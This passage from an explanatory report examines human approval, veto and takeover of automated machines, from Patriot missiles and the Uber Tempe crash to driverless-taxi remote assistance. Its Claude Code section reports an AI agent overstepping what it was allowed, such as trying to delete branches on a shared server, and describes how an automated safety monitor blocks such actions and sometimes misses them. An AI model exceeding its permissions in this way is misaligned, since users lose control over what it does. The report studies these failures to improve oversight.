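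Approvals can also expire. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second crosses a three-metre aisle in two seconds, so an approval based on a picture of an empty aisle is soon out of date. The approval for a lift could expire after a few seconds, or as soon as the scanner detects someone new.

| Mechanism | If nobody answers | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Select-before-operate | The selection lapses and the breaker does not move | The operator has the wrong breaker in mind |
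| Arm-then-execute | Nothing fires, but without a timer the circuit stays armed | Both commands follow the same faulty plan |
| Two-hand control | The machine does not start, or stops | Another person has a hand in the machine |
| Two-person rule | The command does not go out | Both people trust the same wrong information |
| Read-back | The controller asks again, though the pilot may already be following the instruction | The instruction itself is wrong |
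| Expiring approval | The request lapses and the machine has to ask again | The scene changes before the approval expires |

In most of these cases, the system does not act until a person confirms the command. Waiting is safe for a breaker but not always for a robot, which may be holding a crate over someone's head when it asks. The robot should ask before it picks up the crate, while it can still wait safely. Waiting can also cause trouble when many machines ask at once, as when Waymo's driverless taxis sent a surge of confirmation requests during the San Francisco blackout.

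### Approval before action and the right of veto

Under a veto rule, level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine goes ahead unless the supervisor objects. Suppose a supervisor looks at the screen during only half of the veto periods and notices 17% of the wrong commands when looking. The veto then blocks 8.5% of wrong commands. Under an approval rule, the supervisor's absence would delay the work but let no wrong command through.

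A veto makes sense when waiting is more dangerous than acting, as with an incoming missile. For the warehouse robot, the choice depends on whether the command stops or starts movement. The robot should be able to brake without approval but should need approval to resume after a fault.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can work in either way, and both failed in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's friend-or-foe identification was probably not working. The Patriot crew decided to fire with very little time and without the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace.

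On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), headquarters had ordered the battery only to ready its launchers. But the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Nobody had approved the shot, and there was hardly any time to veto it.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended more human oversight. That would have helped in the F/A-18 case, but in the Tornado case people did make the decision, using information from the system they were supposed to check. A confirmer who sees only the machine's own conclusion has a low q, however careful they are.

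The same can happen without automation. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos approved the attack, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos still wants a person to make such decisions in ground combat, but thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. This is a good use of AI in confirmation because it gives the person a reason to doubt a command that all the other evidence seems to support.

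### Rules for weapons

The US Department of Defense sets out policy on approval and veto in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself. If it is "operator-supervised", an operator can end the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, which amounts to a veto.

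The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and three before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only objects, not people, as targets.

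The directive also requires a weapon to end an attack or obtain further input from an operator if it can't complete the attack within the intended time and area, so the original approval in effect expires.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists this January 2023 text as the latest version. However, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, which ended in early September, and yearly reviews after that. In June, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends keeping the directive's categories but tightening the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones.

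The Pentagon's plans point towards the veto. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

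On 21 November 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and gave themselves two years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to making it binding. The experts who draft the text may still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block the result.

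### Habituation

Most wrong approvals in ordinary workplaces happen because people get used to being asked to confirm. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings and found that activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared. It fell less when the warning looked different each time. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

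People do not ignore every warning, however. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) analysed about 25 million warnings in two web browsers. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and fraudulent sites. They clicked through 70% of the warnings about insecure connections in Google Chrome and 33% in Mozilla Firefox. The browsers had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap.

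AI agents have produced much new evidence about confirmation because they ask for permission many times an hour. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%. These rates do not prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. If 97% of commands were safe, a user who judged every one correctly would approve 97% of them.

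In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check based on a language model blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed.

These figures come from a company that was arguing for the automatic check, and the testers were not risking their own work, which may have made them less careful. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline from 17% to 5% over a session, since the testers had equally little to lose at the start. In an earlier evaluation, the automatic check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. It usually detected the danger in the missed cases but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent.

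Users also turn off confirmation prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and that almost half of active command-line users had written rules to approve certain commands automatically. The warehouse supervisor might similarly avoid approval requests by giving a colleague the approval password before lunch.

### When the confirmer shares the mistake

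On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received an official phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill with a recorded message that included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer believed the attack was real, selected the live alert, and clicked "yes" on the software's confirmation prompt.

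The prompt could have caught an accidental click, but the officer meant to send the alert. Asking the same person again hardly raises q when that person has misunderstood the situation. Other staff had understood that it was a drill, so a second approver might well have stopped the alert. The agency introduced a two-person rule afterwards. It also had no message ready for a false alarm and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. A site that lets someone confirm a critical command should also prepare the command that cancels it.

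In August 1988 Soviet controllers sent the Mars probe Phobos 1 a command sequence without noticing that one character was missing. The error started a test routine that switched off the thrusters controlling the probe's orientation. Its solar panels turned away from the Sun, the batteries ran down, and the controllers permanently lost contact. By most accounts, they had sent the sequence while the computer that normally checked commands was out of order. The test routine was meant for use on the ground, so the best protection would have been to make it impossible to start in flight.

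NASA was luckier with Voyager 2. In July 2023 controllers lost contact with the spacecraft after accidentally sending commands that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. They regained contact two weeks later by sending a very strong signal. Even if that had failed, one of the regular automatic resets built into the spacecraft would have realigned its antenna in October. Such resets work even when every person in the chain has approved the wrong command.

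### Approving a plan or approving each action

A robot steered by a language model can present a whole plan before it starts: fetch the crate from shelf 14, carry it down aisle 3, and put it on packing table 3. The supervisor can approve the whole plan once or approve each step. With 40 jobs of 20 steps a day, approving whole plans means 40 prompts instead of 800. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, about one plan in 50 contains a mistake, so each plan prompt is also more likely than a step prompt to contain a mistake the supervisor could catch.

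People seem to read plans more critically than individual actions. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual actions. A rejection does not always mean the plan was wrong, since the user may prefer a different approach, but users who reject more than a third of plans are evidently not approving them by reflex.

One weakness of an approved plan is that the scene can change after approval. A worker may have stepped into aisle 3 since the supervisor approved the route. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also notes that an early error in a long task may not be discovered until it is difficult to recover.

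The other is that people approve a goal without approving every way to reach it. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Similarly, a supervisor who approves "clear the table" has not agreed to let the arm push a knife towards a packer.

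Combining the two methods is better for the warehouse robot. The supervisor approves the plan together with its limits, which specify the crate, aisles, height and duration. If the robot has to go outside these limits, for instance because a pallet blocks the aisle, it requests approval again. A critical step within the plan, such as a lift over an occupied aisle, still needs its own approval immediately beforehand.

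The designers also have to decide what the robot does after a refusal. When the automatic check blocks an action by Claude Code, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to ask a person, and if nobody is available, Anthropic's system ends the process. A robot's alternative plan needs the same checks as the original because it may be worse. If the robot is holding a crate, its fallback controller has to lower the crate and park the robot before the process ends.

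### Free, confirmed and forbidden commands

The site can now sort the warehouse robot's commands into three groups. The table is an example for the imaginary site and would differ for a robot with a different load or neighbours.

| Command | Group | Who confirms | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, lower a crate, park | Free | Nobody | – |
| Drive in approved aisles within the speed limit | Free | Nobody | – |
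| Carry a permitted crate at knee height | Free | Nobody | – |
| Lift a crate over an occupied aisle | Confirmed | A worker who can see the aisle | The crate stays on the shelf |
| Tip a crate into the waste compactor | Confirmed | The supervisor, who sees a picture of the contents | The robot puts the crate aside |
| Enter an area that has just been rearranged | Confirmed | The supervisor, after someone has checked the map | The robot waits in its approved area |
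| Restart after a fault | Confirmed | The technician beside the robot | The power stays off |
| Drive faster than 0.3 m/s with person detection muted | Forbidden | – | – |
| Change its own speed, force or zone limits | Forbidden | – | – |
| Move while a technician has locked the power switch | Forbidden | – | – |

Commands that bring the robot closer to a safe state need no confirmation, because asking for it would only delay them. The forbidden commands are those that no one on the shift should be able to approve under pressure. Claude Code has a similar group, called "hard denies", which its automatic check never approves, though a user can leave the mode that uses this check or run the command personally. On the robot, the ban has to be built into the safety controller or the power switch, not just written in the language model's instructions.

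The worker who confirms a lift should see the aisle directly, because a camera image from the robot would repeat the Patriot crew's problem. The system should also record who approved what. To check whether workers catch bad requests, the site can plant harmless test requests that look wrong, such as a lift over a mannequin, and count how many they refuse. If they refuse three out of 20, q is around 15%, although with so few tests the true value could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

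## Taking over from the machine on the spot

A supervisor who confirms a lift can take a few seconds to decide, because the crate is still on the shelf. In a takeover the machine is usually moving already, so the person has to understand the situation while it changes. Nearly all measurements of how long this takes come from cars.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the warehouse robot can't get past a fallen pallet and signals a packer nearby to take over. The packer has to notice the signal, work out what the robot is carrying and who is close to it, and decide whether to back the robot out or lower the crate first. The packer then picks up the hand-held control and moves the joystick. The robot has to drop its own plan and follow the joystick. If it does so only for the wheels, the software still controls the arm while the packer drives.

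Different factors slow different steps of a takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the traffic around them looked up and pressed the mode switch sooner. Drivers with little mental capacity to spare took longer to make their first deliberate input. Moving the arms from another activity to the controls can take longer than perceiving and understanding the request, so a louder alarm speeds up only part of a takeover.

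The machine can also disengage after the driver has begun to act. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance on ordinary roads. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the assistance was still engaged.

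### What supervising does to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), mainly for industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not automate, including rescuing the process when the automation fails. Operators who rarely control the process lose their skill, although they need more skill than usual when something goes wrong. They also lack a current picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. She also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

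In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers perform flight-simulator tasks while an automatic system managed the engines. The volunteers detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 82% when its reliability varied. Volunteers who only had to supervise the system detected failures well, so the missed failures came from combining supervision with other work, as a packer next to a robot has to do.

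Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many struggled to track their position without a map display or to recognise instrument failures. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopy centres found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. That study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the decline.

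### Measured takeover times

Takeover time usually runs from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard if there is no request, to the first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that researchers generally count steering by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10% as deliberate. In a typical experiment, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants in a driving simulator worked on a memory task until the car requested a takeover seven seconds before a collision would occur. Each participant took over nine times, in different traffic and with tasks of varying difficulty.

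*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over, with 4,556 participants in total. Only five used real cars. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the means for the 520 test conditions had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first, so a car owner facing a first real request may be slower than a practised participant.

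The table shows how far a car travels before the driver does anything.

| Case | Time | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all conditions | 2.72 s | 45 m | 98 m |
| Mean with a handheld device | 3.61 s | 60 m | 130 m |
| Older drivers who had been reading | 4.33 s | 72 m | 156 m |
| Slowest condition | 19.79 s | 330 m | 715 m |
| Notice under UN Regulation 157 | 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |

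The slowest condition gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Takeover times in real cars can be much shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but the drivers were trained test drivers who were supposed to be watching the road.

The effect of traffic on takeover time remains uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that other traffic slowed takeovers by about half a second, whereas *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter times. Drivers may find a busy road harder to assess but also feel more urgency to respond.

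Average takeover times hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could take much longer than the means suggest, and that their analysis measured how long a takeover took, not how well it was done. The older readers in the table had a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common assumption for reaction times, about one in 80 would need more than ten seconds. This is a rough estimate from a test with little urgency, and a more insistent warning would probably make some of them respond faster.

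### What ten seconds' notice covers

The United Nations' amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which may drive at up to 130 km/h on motorway-type roads. A takeover request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, normally starting no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, it may start braking immediately.

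Ten seconds' notice is more than three times the mean takeover time, but it does not help with an obstacle that the car has only just detected. At 130 km/h the regulation requires a detection range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in 4.2 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 130 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within about half a second. A driver with an average takeover time would start braking after 98 metres and hit the obstacle. The regulation therefore makes the system responsible for avoiding collisions while it is active. Ten seconds' notice is useful for slower problems, such as worsening weather. The system also has to announce a planned motorway exit early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody takes over.

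Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better with more notice, up to a point. Takeovers get worse when the notice is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need to take over and adding a buffer. This would suit drivers who are slow to take over better than a fixed notice period, but the prediction could be wrong for the drivers who most need extra time.

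Danger can also increase after the driver has taken control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. These figures suggest that collision warnings and emergency braking should stay active after the handover, although they do not prove that the handover caused the danger, since drivers tend to intervene when a situation is getting worse.

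### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

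| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
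| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 71 km/h when its radar detected the woman and at 63 km/h just before it hit her. Every time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

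Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. The system gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. In this crash it could not, so it planned a gradual slowdown, although hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

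The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have served as a second safeguard, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

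That left the operator to intervene, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had little reason to expect trouble. When the system announced that it was disengaging about 19 minutes before the crash, she took control within three seconds, but the next alert came only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

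The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the mean takeover time for Level 2 automation is 2.14 seconds, so an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but with little time to spare.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. The safety culture deserves at least as much weight, because inattention is predictable in this job. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its cars. Cameras filmed the remaining operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, Uber ended the braking suppression, kept Volvo's system active, restored the second operator and installed cameras that raise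 an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Who has control

Uber's conflict between two braking systems shows why designers need to decide in advance which system or person has control. Regulation 157 normally gives priority to the driver, who can override the system by steering with enough force for long enough or by braking harder than it does. According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules allow exceptions. The system may reduce or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre.

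These exceptions make sense because a startled driver might swerve into another car. But they depend on the machine having correct information. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, false readings made an Airbus A330's flight computers push the nose down. The captain pulled back on the stick, which at first seemed to have no effect, and more than 100 people were injured. A machine that can reject a person's command therefore needs better evidence than a single sensor. Letting either the person or the machine brake is safer, as long as stopping is safe.

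The person also has to know which mode the machine is in. Mode confusion occurs when someone gives a command that would be correct in another mode. In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators considered it likely that the pilots had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate. Airbus later changed the display to show the full descent rate.

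Regulation 157 requires a symbol for the active mode and an indication that drivers can see in their peripheral vision. The indication must change when the system requests a takeover. Switching the system off must not automatically start another function that continues to steer or control speed, because a driver might then believe the car was still driving itself.

Accidental takeovers are dangerous for the same reason. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were investigating a landing-gear light when someone apparently nudged the control column, which disengaged the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed the gradual descent in time, and 101 people died. Regulation 157 requires protection against accidental takeovers, for example by making the driver press the off switch twice. The system must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering when it switches off. If a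 driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows, but the system keeps steering and prompts the driver to take over. If the driver never responds, the system stops the car.

A warehouse robot can usually make the takeover easier by stopping first, which a car in a motorway lane cannot do safely. The packer could then use a hand-held control with a joystick and a three-position switch, which is common on industrial robots. The robot moves only while the packer holds the switch in the middle position, and stops if the packer lets go or squeezes hard in fright. While this control is active, the robot should reject movement commands from every other source. A light on the robot should show when the packer has control, because a packer who gets no response from the joystick for a second may push it harder.

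### What driver monitoring can achieve

Regulators increasingly rely on monitoring to ensure that someone is ready to take over. China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems requires Level 3 systems to monitor the driver's readiness, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. A UN forum approved global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, says that a system that relies on a person must verify that the person is ready before handing over control.

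Readiness is difficult to measure. Regulation 157 considers a driver available if the car has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the signs stop, the car warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before requesting a takeover. A driver who fell asleep just after the last sign could therefore travel for 45 seconds, or 1.6 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car requests a takeover. That delay may be acceptable while the car is driving competently, but it would be far too long for a Level 2 system that might steer towards a barrier at any moment.

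Even watching the road is weak evidence that a driver is ready to take over. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car failed to avoid an obstacle, 21 of them (28%) crashed into it, although they were looking at it and a camera would have classified them as attentive. Many of these drivers had expected the car to react.

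Drivers also adapt to monitoring. In a study published by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2024, 14 volunteers drove a Tesla with its Autopilot assistance for about a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also looked away and did other things more often around the time of the warnings. The car checked for hands on the wheel, and drivers might have found it harder to adapt this way to a good camera. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to doubt that fewer warnings mean better supervision.

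Monitoring is still useful. Live alerts might well have interrupted the Uber operator's viewing long before the crash, and a Level 3 car needs to detect whether its driver is asleep. But monitoring does not shorten the time a person needs to understand a situation. It also cannot detect whether someone staring at an obstacle intends to brake, so the 28% who crashed on the test track needed a car that would brake by itself.

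## Remote supervision and lost connections

A packer who takes over the warehouse robot stands beside it and can see what it is carrying. At night, the nearest person able to help may be in another city, with only camera images and a network connection. Most of the evidence on how well remote supervision works comes from driverless taxis.

In remote assistance, a person advises the machine, which still controls its own motion. It can reject a bad suggestion, and if the connection drops, it can carry on or at least park. In remote driving, the person controls the motion, so a lost connection leaves the machine without a driver.

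### Advice, nudges and remote driving

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff, and his office published their replies. Aurora designed its driverless lorries not to accept remote commands for steering, braking or acceleration, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Someone who broke into the system therefore could not steer a lorry either. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also replied that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles.

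Tesla is the exception. According to its letter, operators may drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla argues that an operator can quickly move a car out of a dangerous position, while a field worker would first have to get there.

What counts as remote driving is less clear at very low speeds. Tesla's operators can "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards. Waymo has a tool with which specially trained staff could move a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder, at 2 mph and with fixed steering angles, which would make drivers approaching from behind safer. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training, and it does not count this as remote driving.

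### One request from start to finish

The car's software sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous and, according to Waymo's letter, can do so even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. Simple questions concern whether the car is clean or empty, while harder ones concern a path around an obstacle. If all qualified agents are busy, the request waits.

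The remote agent then needs a view of the scene. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see what the software intends to do next. Motional's cars typically stop and send a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Seeing the plan saves time, but it also makes it easier to agree without looking closely, which is a general risk when people are asked to confirm a system's proposals.

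Waymo's agents answer within seconds on average. The car stays in control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases its software resolves the question before the agent answers. If a suggestion arrives, the software checks it against current sensor data. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines. They do not watch the cars between requests, so nobody would notice a problem that a car's own software had missed, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as overseeing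 the fleet.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, but Waymo's own figures put an upper limit on how often its agents could. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week for about 400,000 weekly trips, or less than 1.8 minutes per trip. If each answer takes half a minute, agents can give at most three or four per trip on average. The true number may be far lower, since agents also spend time waiting and dealing with collisions.

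Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. The company presents this as progress in lane changing and avoidance. However, because these figures are shares rather than totals, they do not show how much less help the cars need.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. This is the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School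 Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A month earlier, after other incidents with school buses, Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars.

Markey's office uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether the images were out of date, but neither is a likely explanation. Only Waymo's overseas staff work with foreign licences, and the bus had its stop arms out before and after the agent answered, so a split-second delay would hardly have mattered.

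The doubt about the car's ability to check the agent's input is better founded. A car can check a suggested path against its own measurements, for example by detecting a cyclist in the way, but the answer to a factual question is harder to check because the car asks when its own software is uncertain. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly, but it started moving again because of the agent's answer.

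A safer design could make the car wait for a second agent to confirm a "No" before it passes, because a wrong "No" endangers children, while a wrong "Yes" only delays the passenger by a minute. The second check would help less if both agents were looking at the same images. Waymo also evaluates agents partly on how quickly they handle requests, which gives them a reason not to double-check their answers.

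### Driving with a delayed picture

The companies' letters and their later answers to Markey's office give the following figures for the delay between vehicle and operator, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | One-way delay | Remote driving | If the connection fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No | The lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No | Not given |
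| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | No | The car moves to a safe position or stays in one |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No | The car brings itself to a safe state |
| Tesla | Not given | Up to 16 km/h | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | No | The car drives on until it can pull over |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No | The car can pull over by itself |

Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer. At 50 km/h a car covers 2.1 metres in 150 ms and 3.5 metres in 250 ms. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that no research has established a limit for remote assistance.

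Waymo and Zoox argue that the delay matters much less for assistance, because the car avoids collisions without help. They are probably right, since a person takes seconds to understand a scene and answer, and an extra tenth of a second of transmission delay changes little. It matters more that the car can wait safely until the answer arrives.

In remote driving the delay counts twice, since the image has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. Suppose someone drives the warehouse robot remotely with a delay of 250 ms each way, a reaction time of one second and a braking delay of 0.2 seconds, or 1.7 seconds in all. With 1.05 metres free ahead and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the formula for the highest safe speed gives

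v = 1.5 × (√(1.7² + 2 × 1.05 / 1.5) − 1.7) ≈ 0.56 m/s

A person standing beside the robot could drive it with a joystick at 0.73 m/s, and the scanner and safety controller allow 1.5 m/s. The protective stop should therefore stay active while a remote operator is driving.

Tesla's records show that a speed limit alone does not prevent crashes during remote driving. In July 2025 a safety monitor in Austin requested help because the car would not move forward. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h). In January 2026 another operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph (14 km/h). Electrek (2026) describes both crashes and reports a third in Houston, the first for which Tesla listed the driver as "remote" in its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety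 regulator.

Both Austin cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both operators also stayed below the 10 mph limit. If the signal's round trip takes half a second and the operator's reaction time is average, a car at 9 mph travels about 6 metres in the 1.5 seconds before it starts to brake, and at least another 1.5 metres while braking. According to Tesla's letter, remote driving must also start from a standstill, with limited acceleration and software checks on the connection and the car's condition, but these conditions would not stop an operator from steering into a fence.

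Three of the 22 incidents Tesla had reported by July 2026 involved remote driving. That seems a lot for something the company describes as rare, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many times operators have driven without a crash. The consequences have been slight so far. EVWire, which reproduces the 17 reports up to March 2026, gives an average speed of 5.9 mph and notes no major injuries. In its letter of 26 March 2026, Tesla did not answer the senator's question about crashes involving remote staff. The two Austin cases became public in May, when Tesla lifted the redactions from its reports.

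### How many operators a fleet needs

The minimum number of operators follows from three quantities:

A = N × r × h

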